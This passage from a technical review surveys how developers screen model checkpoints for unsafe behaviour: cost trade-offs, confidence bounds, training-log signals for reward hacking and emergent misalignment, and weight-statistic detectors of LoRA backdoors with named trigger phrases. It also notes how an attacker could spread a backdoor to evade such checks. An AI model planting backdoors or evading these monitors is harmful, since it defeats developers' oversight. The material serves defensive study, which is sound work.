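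The two arrangements also need different screen settings. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, on tests for tropical diseases, recommends starting with a highly sensitive test and then using a highly specific one. The second test can be expensive because only people with a positive first result receive it. Suppose a developer lowers the screen's threshold until it catches 99% of unsafe checkpoints but also flags 20% of safe ones. At 2% prevalence, evaluate on flag would then need 216 evaluations. If the tests are independent, it would catch 89% of unsafe checkpoints, almost as many as evaluating all 1,000. With the same setting, reject on flag would discard 196 safe checkpoints.

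### Expected cost

To choose between the arrangements, a developer has to put evaluation fees, lost checkpoints and harm on one scale. Let S be the cost of screening one checkpoint, E the cost of evaluating it, R the cost of rejecting a safe one, and H the harm from releasing an unsafe one. Then

expected cost per checkpoint = S + E × (share evaluated) + R × (share safe but rejected) + H × (share unsafe but accepted).

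If we assume that the behavioral evaluation never fails a safe checkpoint, S is zero when there is no screen.

| | Evaluated | Safe but rejected | Unsafe but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 1 | 0 | π(1 − s2) |
| Reject on flag | 1 − q | (1 − π)f | π[(1 − s1)(1 − s2) + c] |
| Evaluate on flag | q | 0 | π(1 − s1·s2 − c) |

For an example, take 2% prevalence, S = $1, E = $800 and R = $10,000. The values for R and H are invented. These are the totals for 1,000 checkpoints:

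| | H = $100,000, independent misses | H = $1 million, independent misses | H = $1 million, maximum overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | $1.00 million | $2.80 million | $2.80 million |
| Reject on flag | $1.01 million | $1.28 million | $2.98 million |
| Evaluate on flag | $0.50 million | $4.71 million | $3.01 million |

A different option is cheapest in each column. With independent misses, evaluate on flag is cheapest until the harm from one unsafe release reaches about $217,000, and reject on flag is cheapest above that. The harm might be below this figure for an experimental checkpoint that only a few researchers will use, but almost certainly not for a model released to the public. With the maximum overlap, the developer in the last column would do better without the screen, even though it is just as accurate as before and costs almost nothing.

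The harm, H, is the hardest number to estimate, and for a catastrophic failure any dollar figure is close to guesswork. It is easier to calculate the break-even value of H and ask whether the actual harm could plausibly be larger.

Toxicologists have used this kind of calculation for decades. *Screening Toxic Chemicals* weighs a test's price and error rates against the social cost of clearing a chemical that causes cancer or rejecting one that doesn't. It finds that the best screening test is not necessarily the most accurate or the cheapest. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier analysis that found lifetime cancer studies in rodents were not cost-effective for most chemicals. Its own model adds the cost of delay, since people remain exposed to a harmful chemical while a slow test runs. In its examples, speed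 greatly affected a test's value, even when the faster test reduced uncertainty less. A developer can include delay in E by adding the cost of holding up a training run or a release while an evaluation finishes.

### What a small test can establish

All of these results depend on s1, which researchers usually measure on a few dozen unsafe models. Suppose a screen catches all 50 in its test set. If its true miss rate is m and the models are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − m)^50. This falls to 5% when m is 5.8%. A true miss rate of nearly 6% is therefore still compatible with the result, in the sense that a one-sided 95% confidence bound does not exclude it. For n models and no misses, Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the general formula

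upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n),

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Drug safety staff use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at about 3/n (*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*). For 50 models that gives 6%.

| Unsafe models tested | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
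| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Carter and Woolson warn that a small study with no false negatives can create unreasonable optimism. They also use the formula to plan study size. To show with 95% confidence that a screen misses less than 5% of unsafe models, a researcher needs to test it on 59 unsafe models and have it catch them all. Showing that it misses less than 1% requires 299 unsafe models, again with no misses.

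False-positive rates need the same treatment. Bulut's screen flagged 7 of 320 safe models, which puts the one-sided 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate at 4.07%. At that rate, the screen would flag 40 of the 980 safe checkpoints instead of 21, and the share of flags that are correct would fall from 44% to 30%. The catch rate is less certain, with a 95% interval from 73% to 96%, so the screen might miss anywhere from 1 to 5 of the 20 unsafe checkpoints.

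The formula also assumes that the test models are independent. Bulut made the 47 backdoored models from only 16 random seeds, so models from the same seed shared trigger phrases and training tasks. The interval for the catch rate accounts for this. In an extreme case, 50 test models might come from 10 training recipes, with the screen catching either every model from a recipe or none. The effective sample size would then be 10, and a perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%.

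## Checking the training logs

Engineers read training logs mainly to see whether a run is about to fail, and researchers have mostly tested log signals on runs that crash or stop improving. No published study appears to report how often any of these signals misses checkpoints labeled unsafe. The closest evidence comes from a few fine-tuning experiments in which researchers tracked the loss or gradient norm and also tested the model's behavior.

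### Loss spikes and spectral measures

Engineers call a sudden jump in the loss a spike, or a loss explosion if the run doesn't recover. A loss explosion can waste weeks of computing. The gradient norm sometimes grows rapidly beforehand, but it can also rise while a model is learning normally, and its usual size differs between models and layers.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, looked for a clearer warning in the weight matrices. A matrix stretches inputs more in some directions than in others. The direction it stretches most is its principal singular vector, and the amount of stretching is its spectral norm. Spectral alignment measures how closely an input points along that direction:

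spectral alignment = (projection of the input onto the direction) / (length of the input).

The result lies between −1 and 1. In a healthy layer, it is positive for some inputs in a batch and negative for others. If it has the same sign for nearly all of them, the updates keep strengthening the same direction. The spectral norm then grows, and the activations and gradients grow with it until the loss explodes. Finding the direction takes only a few repeated multiplications by the matrix, so the check adds little compute to training.

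Qiu and colleagues deliberately made two small language models fail and trained a stable version of each for comparison. The loss of the first, a 12-layer GPT-2 model with a known instability at low numerical precision, exploded around step 11,000. The second, Qwen2.5-0.5B with the learning rate set too high, failed around step 647. The table also includes the stable rank, a rough count of the directions a matrix uses (its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm).

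| Signal | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of the weights | 7.5 was normal | About 2.5 came before the failure |
| Spectral norm of the gradient | Fell from 0.08 to 0.01 as the problem developed | About 0.01 in both the stable and the failing run |
| Stable rank of the weights | About 9 in both runs | About 400 in the failing run, with a sharp drop just before the end |
| Largest activation | 20 was normal | 20 meant failure |
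| Average spectral alignment | Near 0 when stable, below −0.2 by step 6,671 when failing | Near 0 when stable, about −0.2 by step 76 when failing |

Only spectral alignment changed in the same way both times. It gave more than 4,000 steps of warning in the first run and about 570 in the second. But two failures are too few to establish a miss rate, even for explosions. By the formula for a perfect score on a small test, a measure that caught both could still miss up to 78% of them. Both runs also failed for numerical reasons. A model can learn to deceive its users through stable updates, which we would not expect to change its spectral alignment.

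A safety screen has to predict how a model will behave on inputs it did not train on, and the gradient norm is a poor guide even to ordinary performance on such inputs. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that, in its image classifiers, the gradient norm had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on the training images but only 0.24 with accuracy on held-out ones.

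### Entropy and the gap between training and sampling

Reinforcement learning adds signals of its own. In this kind of training the model writes answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and the updates make high-reward answers more likely. Developers usually log the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum covers every possible next token and p is its probability. A model that gives two tokens a 50% chance each has an entropy of 1 bit. If the chances are 99% and 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. When entropy falls very low, the model keeps producing much the same answers and has stopped exploring.

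Another signal is the training-inference gap, which arises because developers normally use a fast program to sample answers and a different one to compute the training updates. Both programs hold the same weights, but they do the arithmetic differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the sampling program gives it 0.49, the ratio is about 1.02. The gap is the standard deviation of this ratio over all the tokens in a training step.

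Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, tracked the gap while training a 30-billion-parameter model on math problems. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. They destabilized one run by giving rare tokens too much weight. In that run, the gap had clearly grown while entropy and gradient norm still looked normal, and all three were abnormal by the time training collapsed. Entropy was also hard to use as a warning sign because it fell in some failing runs and rose in others.

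The early warning matters because a larger gap distorts the updates, which widens the gap further. Dong and colleagues report that going back to an earlier checkpoint did not prevent the collapse. But the signal may be much weaker in dense models, where every token passes through the whole network. The gap rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in the mixture-of-experts model, but only from 0.0106 to 0.0108 in a dense 7-billion-parameter model.

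The "objective-level hacking" in the paper's title is a bias in how much each token counts in the updates. It is different from reward hacking and can arise even when the grader is perfect. Dong and colleagues measured accuracy on a math competition, so their results don't include a miss rate for reward hacking or any other unsafe behavior.

### Reward curves and reward hacking

The log also records the reward, and a rising reward can be a bad sign. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma advises developers who see this pattern to look at the separate parts of the reward and audit the model's behavior.

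*Predictable GRPO* (2026) uses the difference between training reward and held-out reward to detect reward hacking. In a healthy run, the two rewards level off together. In one of the settings tested, held-out reward never kept pace with training reward for two of the models, Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. However, memorizing the training problems would produce a similar difference, and the check would miss a model that exploits a loophole present in both sets of problems, because its two rewards would differ little. Measuring held-out reward also requires grading the model's answers, so the check is a small behavioral test, which many developers already run.

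In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict the onset of reward hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack. They recorded 325 runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and classified the answers as correct, hacking or other. They then fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset for eight new training recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each recipe.

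The simulator needs labeled answers, so it can't screen checkpoints from the training logs alone. But Deng and colleagues recorded the reward at every step alongside the hacking labels, and they plan to release the data. Researchers could then count how many hacking-dominated checkpoints a rule based on the reward curve would pass.

### The sharp transition in emergent misalignment

If emergent misalignment began suddenly and was visible in the training log, a developer could discard the checkpoints saved after that point. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern, a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior, when they trained a very small LoRA adapter of rank 1.

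Their method follows the adapter's path through training. At each step, a researcher subtracts the current adapter from the adapter five steps earlier and from the adapter five steps later, then computes the cosine similarity of the two differences. The similarity is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if the adapter has reversed direction, so a spike toward +1 marks a sharp turn.

Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 6,000 pairs of risky and safe financial advice. They trained on risky advice, then safe, then risky again, and also in the opposite order. Training on risky advice produced misalignment. The adapter's path turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but the turn did not match the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later phases. The path kept oscillating whether the model was getting better or worse.

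The gradient norm was lower during training on safe advice than on risky advice. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model was resisting misalignment and needed larger updates to learn it. Answer length could also explain the difference, because the safe answers were at first much longer, and a gradient averaged over more tokens tends to be less noisy and therefore smaller. Even if length isn't the explanation, nobody has set a gradient-norm threshold on one group of fine-tunes and tested it on another, so the miss rate is unknown.

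Answer length also explained Rao and colleagues' most striking behavioral result. Forty examples of safe advice seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and further examples of risky advice did not bring it back. When they matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers, risky advice made the model misaligned again. They conclude that emergent misalignment exists but is more fragile than earlier work implied, and that some of the evidence for it may come from superficial features of the data. A screen based on the transition seen in one dataset could be detecting the same features.

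The gradient's direction may be more informative than its size. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares the gradients of training examples with those of a fine-tuned model's misaligned answers, and uses the similarity to trace the bad behavior to the insecure code that caused it. But someone has to collect the misaligned answers first, so the method helps explain a failure that a behavioral test has already found.

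### Why a smooth curve is weak evidence of safety

The training log shows how well the model is learning whatever the training signal rewards. For each token in the training data, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the data contains an insult, and training raises the probability of its key word from 1% to 50%. The loss on that word falls from 4.6 to 0.7. The same rise in probability for a polite word would reduce the loss by the same amount. Likewise, in reinforcement learning, an answer that fools the grader earns the same reward as an honest one.

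In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on harmful data from narrow subjects. In most cases, the models became more misaligned as their training loss fell. They also tried different learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, but found no run with similar or lower loss and clearly better behavior. A developer can't treat low loss as a warning sign, because training on good data is also meant to lower the loss.

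Task learning and misalignment can also happen at different times. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained models on insecure code for about 40 steps and tested checkpoints along the way. In the runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint had learned 93% of the task on average. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that point at step 8, so it had little left to learn for most of its training. When models were trained on reckless medical advice, which is closer to the harm the tests measured, misalignment appeared much earlier, after they had learned 39% of the task on average.

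No single cut-off on progress would have worked, even for the insecure code. Some checkpoints were still safe after the model had fully learned the task, while the last safe checkpoint in one run of Qwen3-235B came at 75% progress. Only 2 of the 12 open models became misaligned in both of their runs. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early, but they found the safe stopping points by testing behavior.

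The loss is also an average, so rare behavior has little effect on it. Suppose one training example in 1,000 contains a backdoor trigger, and the loss on those examples falls from 4 to almost 0 as the model learns the backdoor. The overall loss falls by only 0.004, which is probably too small to distinguish from normal variation between batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly notes that the overall loss can improve gradually while performance on individual tasks changes abruptly.

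Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as math problems, can also break a model's safety training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of why. According to the theory, the first updates seem harmless because they are almost at right angles to the directions in the weights that safety depends on, but the curvature of the loss then bends the training path toward those directions. If the theory is right, the absence of problems early in a run is weak evidence that later checkpoints are safe.

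### The local learning coefficient

Researchers can measure the shape of the loss around a checkpoint as well as the loss at the checkpoint itself. One measure of this shape, the local learning coefficient (λ), is lower when the weights can change in more ways without making the loss much worse. Mathematicians call a loss surface with many such ways degenerate.

Take a model with one weight, w, whose loss rises as w² when the weight moves away from its trained value of 0. The loss stays below a small limit ε as long as w is between −√ε and √ε, so the width of the allowed range is proportional to ε^(1/2). If the loss rises as w⁴ instead, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4). Making the limit 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. In general,

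volume of weight settings with extra loss below ε ≈ constant × ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor. The coefficient is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second, and a weight that has no effect on the loss contributes 0.

Nobody can compute this volume directly for a large model, so researchers sample. They make many slightly altered copies of the weights, favoring copies with low loss, and calculate

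estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the copies − loss of the checkpoint),

where nβ sets how strongly the sampling favors low loss. This takes many passes through the model for each checkpoint, so it costs far more than reading a log.

The estimate marks stages of learning in small models, and researchers have applied it to models of up to 9 billion parameters. But Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that the standard sampling method fails in a 1-billion-parameter model. It moves each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. When the sampled copies stay close enough to the original model to preserve its predictions, the estimate reflects only the sampler's starting assumptions.

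Ji and colleagues tried a more careful method on all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B, using a bracket-matching skill whose mechanism they had already worked out. They measured how curved the loss was around each of the model's 144 components, and how much the predictions changed when they removed that component. The two measurements changed together during training, with a median correlation of 0.51, but largely because of a trend shared across the whole model. Such measurements alone can't identify which computation has changed, as they note, so a jump in λ could mean that the model has learned to match brackets or to deceive its users.

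Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, argues that studying how models develop during training could help developers predict and monitor what the models learn. There appears to be no published test of the local learning coefficient as a safety alarm, so its miss rate is unknown. Schreiber and Goldstein's runs would suit such a test because they trained each model on secure as well as insecure code. A useful alarm would flag the misaligned checkpoints but not the secure-code ones.

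## Checking the weights for abnormal statistics

A weight check searches a model's weights for traces of unsafe training. Unlike the training log, the weights contain what the model has learned. Nearly all published tests of these checks concern backdoors, so the reported miss rates are poor estimates of how often the checks would miss a checkpoint that has stopped refusing harmful requests or become broadly misaligned.

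To build a weight check, a developer collects models known to be clean or backdoored and subtracts the reference model's weights from each model's weights to get ΔW. The developer then reduces each ΔW to a few statistics and fits a classifier that turns them into a score. To screen a new checkpoint, the developer computes the same statistics and compares the resulting score with a cut-off.

Summarizing the weight changes as statistics keeps the data manageable. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj et al., 2026) compares the two for adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model. The raw changes took about 4 GiB of memory per adapter, so the 850 training adapters would have needed 3.3 TiB, while their statistics fit in 164 MiB. The classifier trained on statistics also detected attacks left out of training better, with an average AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.84 for raw weights, although the raw-weight classifier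 had to stop training after 24 hours.

### Singular values and what they measure

The singular values of a matrix are the amounts by which it stretches inputs in different directions, listed from largest to smallest. The largest is the spectral norm.

Suppose a small weight matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) before fine-tuning, and (3, 4) and (2, 3) afterward. Subtracting gives update A, with the rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). It turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4), which is four times as long, and the input (1, −1) into (0, 0). The singular values are therefore 4 and 0. Suppose another fine-tune produces update B, with the rows (2, 2) and (2, −2). Its entries have the same magnitudes as A's, but B stretches every input by a factor of about 2.83, so both its singular values are about 2.83.

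| Statistic | Formula | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 4 | 2.83 |
| Frobenius norm | √(Σσ²) | 4 | 4 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / Σσ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Entropy | −Σ p ln p, with p = σ / Σσ | 0 | 0.69 |

The two updates have the same Frobenius norm but differ in concentration and entropy, because update A puts the whole change into one direction while update B spreads it evenly across directions. Concentration and entropy could help find backdoors because "when you see this trigger, give that response" is a simple rule, and a model might learn it through a strong change in very few directions.

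### A detector that made no errors

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) tested this idea on adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, which have 2 to 3 billion parameters. It is a revised version of *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*.

They looked at the four matrices (query, key, value and output) that a layer uses for attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. For each matrix, they computed the four statistics in the table and the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are much larger or smaller than the rest. This gave 20 numbers per adapter.

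The calculation takes little compute because a LoRA adapter stores each ΔW as the product of two thin matrices. In a rank-16 adapter, each ΔW has at most 16 nonzero singular values, however large the model is, and a program can compute them from a 16-by-16 matrix.

The classifier was a logistic regression,

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁z₁ + … + w₂₀z₂₀)),

where each z is one of the 20 statistics, rescaled so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Fitting chooses the constant b and the weights w so that backdoored adapters score close to 1 and clean ones close to 0.

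For each model, the researchers calibrated the classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. The clean ones came from eight datasets covering tasks such as following instructions, math and coding. Half of the backdoored ones responded to the rare token "cf" and half to the phrase "Important update:". The trigger appeared in 1% to 5% of their training examples. The researchers fitted the formula on 80% of the calibration adapters and used the rest to set the cut-off.

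They then tested each classifier on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones. The classifiers labeled every adapter correctly for all three models, but with only 50 backdoored adapters, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

No single statistic would have been enough for all three models. Concentration was the most informative for Qwen, with an average AUROC of 0.83 across the four matrices. Kurtosis was best for Llama (0.98) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). The Frobenius norm was the weakest for every model, at 0.57 to 0.61. A developer would therefore need a labeled set of clean and backdoored adapters for each new model family.

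### What the perfect score leaves untested

The test adapters were new, but they were made the same way as the calibration adapters, with the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates. The clean test adapters came from only four of the eight datasets and included no coding or classification tasks. A developer reviewing real fine-tunes would see much more variety.

The adapters also changed only layer 21, the layer the classifier reads. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried other layers and found that clean and backdoored adapters were much harder to separate in an early layer. On a combined measure of separation from 0 to 1, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07. Someone else's adapter might change every layer, and its backdoor could depend mainly on layers the classifier doesn't read.

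Full fine-tunes differ more from what was tested, because their ΔW can have thousands of nonzero singular values instead of 16. The same concentration or entropy would therefore mean something different, and the classifier would at least need recalibrating. The experiments also don't cover models above 3 billion parameters.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knows about the check. Such an attacker could add a training penalty that spreads the backdoor over more directions or more matrices. They expect this to make the backdoor less effective, but they didn't measure how much less.

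Pitzalis and colleagues tested the earlier version of the method, which merges the attention matrices and computes five statistics in total instead of five for each matrix. They used adapters made by others, taken from PADBench, a public library of 13,300. These adapters changed only the query and value matrices. When they calibrated the method on one attack against a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on another, its average AUROC was 0.48, no better than guessing.

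Unfamiliar triggers can't fully explain the weak results, because the AUROC for three of the four attacks was only 0.41 to 0.64 even when calibration and testing used the same attack. The larger model, the missing matrices, the choice of layer and the merging of the matrices could all have contributed. The revised version keeps the matrices separate and might do better, but Pitzalis and colleagues didn't test it.

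Their own detector, Z-PEFT, keeps more detail by computing 16 statistics for each attention head (one of the parallel units in the attention step) in every layer. Its results depended heavily on how closely the test adapters resembled the training ones.

| What was new in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the individual adapters | 0.999 |
| One of four attacks on a news-classification task | 0.91–0.99 |
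| A different style of attack that produces toxic answers | 0.64 |
| A variant of LoRA called AdaLoRA | 0.26 |

When the detector was trained without AdaLoRA adapters, its AUROC on them was 0.26. This is worse than guessing, because it usually scored the backdoored adapters lower than the clean ones. AdaLoRA adjusts the rank of each matrix during training, which probably gives its adapters different singular values whether or not they contain a backdoor. When the detector's training set included AdaLoRA adapters, it separated the backdoored ones from the clean ones perfectly.

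*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) reports a similar gap on a larger scale, with a benchmark of more than 30,000 models. It covers existing detectors that need no clean data, a category broader than weight statistics. These detectors had strong published results but failed on most of the pre-trained models.

### The TrojAI program's sealed tests

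The most extensive independent tests come from TrojAI, a program of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity that began in 2020. "Trojan" is the program's word for a backdoor. The organizers trained 19,264 models, from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters, and backdoored about half of them. Reese and colleagues describe the results in the program's final report (January 2026).

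TrojAI ran as a series of rounds, each with its own task and triggers. Research teams received some labeled models for developing a detector, then packaged the detector as a program and sent it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran it on machines isolated from the internet and returned the scores. The teams never saw the test models, so they couldn't study them by hand, and each detector was tested on models its designers hadn't made.

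One weight-analysis team computed many simple statistics for each layer, including averages, norms, ranks and singular values, and gave them to a classifier built from decision trees. Another team used individual weights directly, as Huster and colleagues (2024) describe in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. They subtracted a reference model's weights, selected the 25 most informative matrices and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them, and fitted a logistic regression. The table gives the AUROC of both methods in the four rounds where the final report lists both.

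| Round and task | Layer statistics | Individual weights | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning, varied settings | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Performance depended more on the round than on which of these two methods was used. Layer statistics had an AUROC of 0.99 in two malware-detection rounds but 0.72 in a third. A developer who had seen only the two better rounds would have badly overestimated how well the method would do in the third.

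Subtracting a reference model helped in some rounds. Without the subtraction, the AUROC of the individual-weight method fell from 0.97 to 0.90 on question answering, but it stayed at 0.89 in round 16.

The individual-weight method also needs models whose weights correspond, which makes fine-tunes of one model easier to compare than models from separate training runs. A network trained from random starting weights can arrange the same internal units in any order, so the 500th weight in one model may not correspond to the 500th in another. Sorting the weights by value before comparing them raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit-recognition networks trained this way. In image models fine-tuned from a shared starting point, the order already matched, and sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 on one architecture.

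A third team's basic check needed no labeled models. A model that sorts inputs into classes has a row of weights for each class in its final layer. If a trigger sends any input to one class, that class's row has to respond to a much wider range of inputs than the others, and its weights tend to add up to an unusually large total. The team looked for such a row with a standard outlier test. This check works when the trigger forces a single class, but a backdoored language model may instead write insecure code or stop refusing harmful requests, and then no single output has to stand out.

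### Sensitivity to the training recipe

Reese and colleagues also tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. Some of these detectors didn't analyze weights. Several that did well in their own round did poorly in others, and none of the third-round entries worked well on fourth-round models. Some later entries transferred better, probably because their designers had seen more kinds of model.

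A separate analysis looked at which training settings were linked to the scores of the best detector in rounds 4 and 6. One was adversarial training, or training a model on inputs altered to fool it. The organizers had added it for reasons unrelated to the backdoors, but it seemed to affect how easily the detector found them. In round 4, models with two triggers were also easier to detect than models with one. The winning detectors may not have used weight analysis, but a weight check could have the same problem, since any training setting that changes the weights can change the statistics the check measures.

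### Why larger models are harder to check

In one TrojAI comparison with the same dataset and type of trigger, weight analysis became less accurate as model size increased. Reese and colleagues warn that other factors changed along with size. A larger model provides more statistics, so the classifier needs more training examples to avoid fitting noise, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others.

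The program also had few large models to learn from. One language-model round supplied 12 models for training and 12 for testing, and another supplied 11 for training and 136 for testing. With a dozen examples and thousands of statistics, some statistics will separate clean from backdoored models by chance. Reconstructing the trigger was arguably the program's most successful approach as models grew, but it takes far more computation than reading weights.

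In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) compared two sizes of Qwen 2.5 using the same recipe. The LoRA adapters taught the models to detect prompt injections, inputs meant to override a model's instructions. The backdoor made the models label any input harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a technical standard.

Each adapter changed 196 matrices. Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of each change by the square root of the number of entries in the matrix, then took the standard deviation across all 196. A high value means training changed some matrices much more than others. The ranges in the table are in units of 0.00001, and the percentages are relative to the clean average.

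| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Range for clean adapters | 10.24–10.52 | 5.78–6.32 |
| Range for backdoored adapters | 10.62–11.19 | 5.73–6.42 |
| Average increase due to the backdoor | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.645 |
| Backdoored adapters missed when no clean one is flagged | 0 of 30 | 11 of 19 |

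The backdoor shifted the statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters in the small model, but by only a quarter of a standard deviation in the large one. The best of the other statistics reached an AUROC of 0.70 in the large model.

These numbers are less certain than they look, because Lelle had only four clean adapters of each size. Lelle also chose the statistic from 19 candidates because it did best on the same small-model adapters, so the perfect score at 1.5 billion parameters is probably too optimistic. Weak backdoors explain some of the misses at 7 billion, but not the whole drop. Six of the 19 adapters came from training sets with only three or five poisoned examples, and most of those had weak backdoors. But in the three adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 96% of the time on average, and their average on the statistic was still the same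 as the clean adapters'.

The backdoor left a smaller trace in the larger model. A larger model has more weights that its main task doesn't need, and many tiny adjustments to them can add up to a strong response. The large model also needed fewer poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, 15 compared with about 23 for the small model.

A backdoor's small effect on the weights is hard to detect from the total size of the weight change. If ordinary training produces a change with a Frobenius norm of 10, and the backdoor adds an orthogonal change with a norm of 1, the combined norm is √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05. A developer could not detect this 0.5% increase from the norm alone if the norms of clean fine-tunes typically differ by 3%.

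The clean adapters also differed more among themselves. Lelle's clean adapters all had the same task and data and differed only in the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training examples. At 7 billion parameters, the seed affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. Adapters from one seed ranged from 5.73 to 6.00, and those from another from 6.14 to 6.38, regardless of how many poisoned examples they were trained on. A real collection of fine-tunes would also differ in task, data, learning rate and length of training.

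Differences among clean adapters may also explain why the two LoRA studies disagree. Lelle found that measures of total size worked best in the small model and that measures of concentration did about as well as guessing, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the reverse. Lelle's adapters all learned one task, so their clean updates were similar in size and a small increase stood out. The clean adapters in the other study were trained on eight datasets, so their updates probably varied widely in size.

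Even within one model, a cut-off may not carry over to a different adapter rank. Lelle's cut-off for rank 16 caught none of the backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The rank is listed in a file that comes with the adapter, so a developer can use a separate cut-off for each rank, but setting one requires clean adapters of that rank.

Weight checks can work on larger models. Pitzalis and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.998 on a 13-billion-parameter model, though the attack was also in the training set. Bulut's screen, which looks for individual words with unusual weight changes, detected one backdoor more easily in a larger model. Scores for clean and backdoored fine-tunes overlapped at 270 million parameters, but the cut-off from the smaller model separated them at 1 billion. That test had only nine backdoored and 27 clean models, and both sizes are small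 by current standards. Another of Bulut's rules, which also used a cut-off from the smaller model, flagged 17 of the 27 clean models.

A developer using weight statistics should therefore calibrate them on clean fine-tunes of the model under review that vary in seed, data and training settings as much as the real submissions do. Four clean examples are too few to show how much clean fine-tunes vary. Training several dozen costs far more than the check itself, but a developer can reuse them for every later checkpoint fine-tuned from the same model.

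## Reading from the weights what training changed

Summary statistics can show that a weight change is unusual, but not what the model learned. A developer whose classifier gives a checkpoint a high score still has to guess which behavior to test. Two studies from November 2026 try to translate the weight difference into words. Khilar looks for the words that trigger a backdoor, and Bulut looks for the words that a backdoored model writes.

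### Scoring a weight change against the vocabulary

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 tokens or more, and stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The model starts from a token's vector when it processes that token, and it compares its final activations with every token's vector to choose the next token. Many small models use the same vectors for both steps. A researcher can therefore calculate how a weight difference affects each token.

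We can measure how much fine-tuning changed a matrix's output for a token by multiplying ΔW by the token's vector and taking the length of the result. Take update A from the discussion of singular values, with the rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). If the token "ledger" has the vector (1, 1), the result is (4, 4), with a length of about 5.7. If "the" has the vector (1, −1), the result is (0, 0). Fine-tuning therefore changed the matrix's output for "ledger" but not for "the", which could mean that the model learned to detect "ledger".

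We can see which words fine-tuning made the model more likely to write by taking the dot product of the change in a layer's output with each token's vector. If the output changed by (4, 4) and "invalid" has the vector (1, 1), "invalid" scores 4 + 4 = 8, while a token with the vector (1, −1) scores 4 − 4 = 0.

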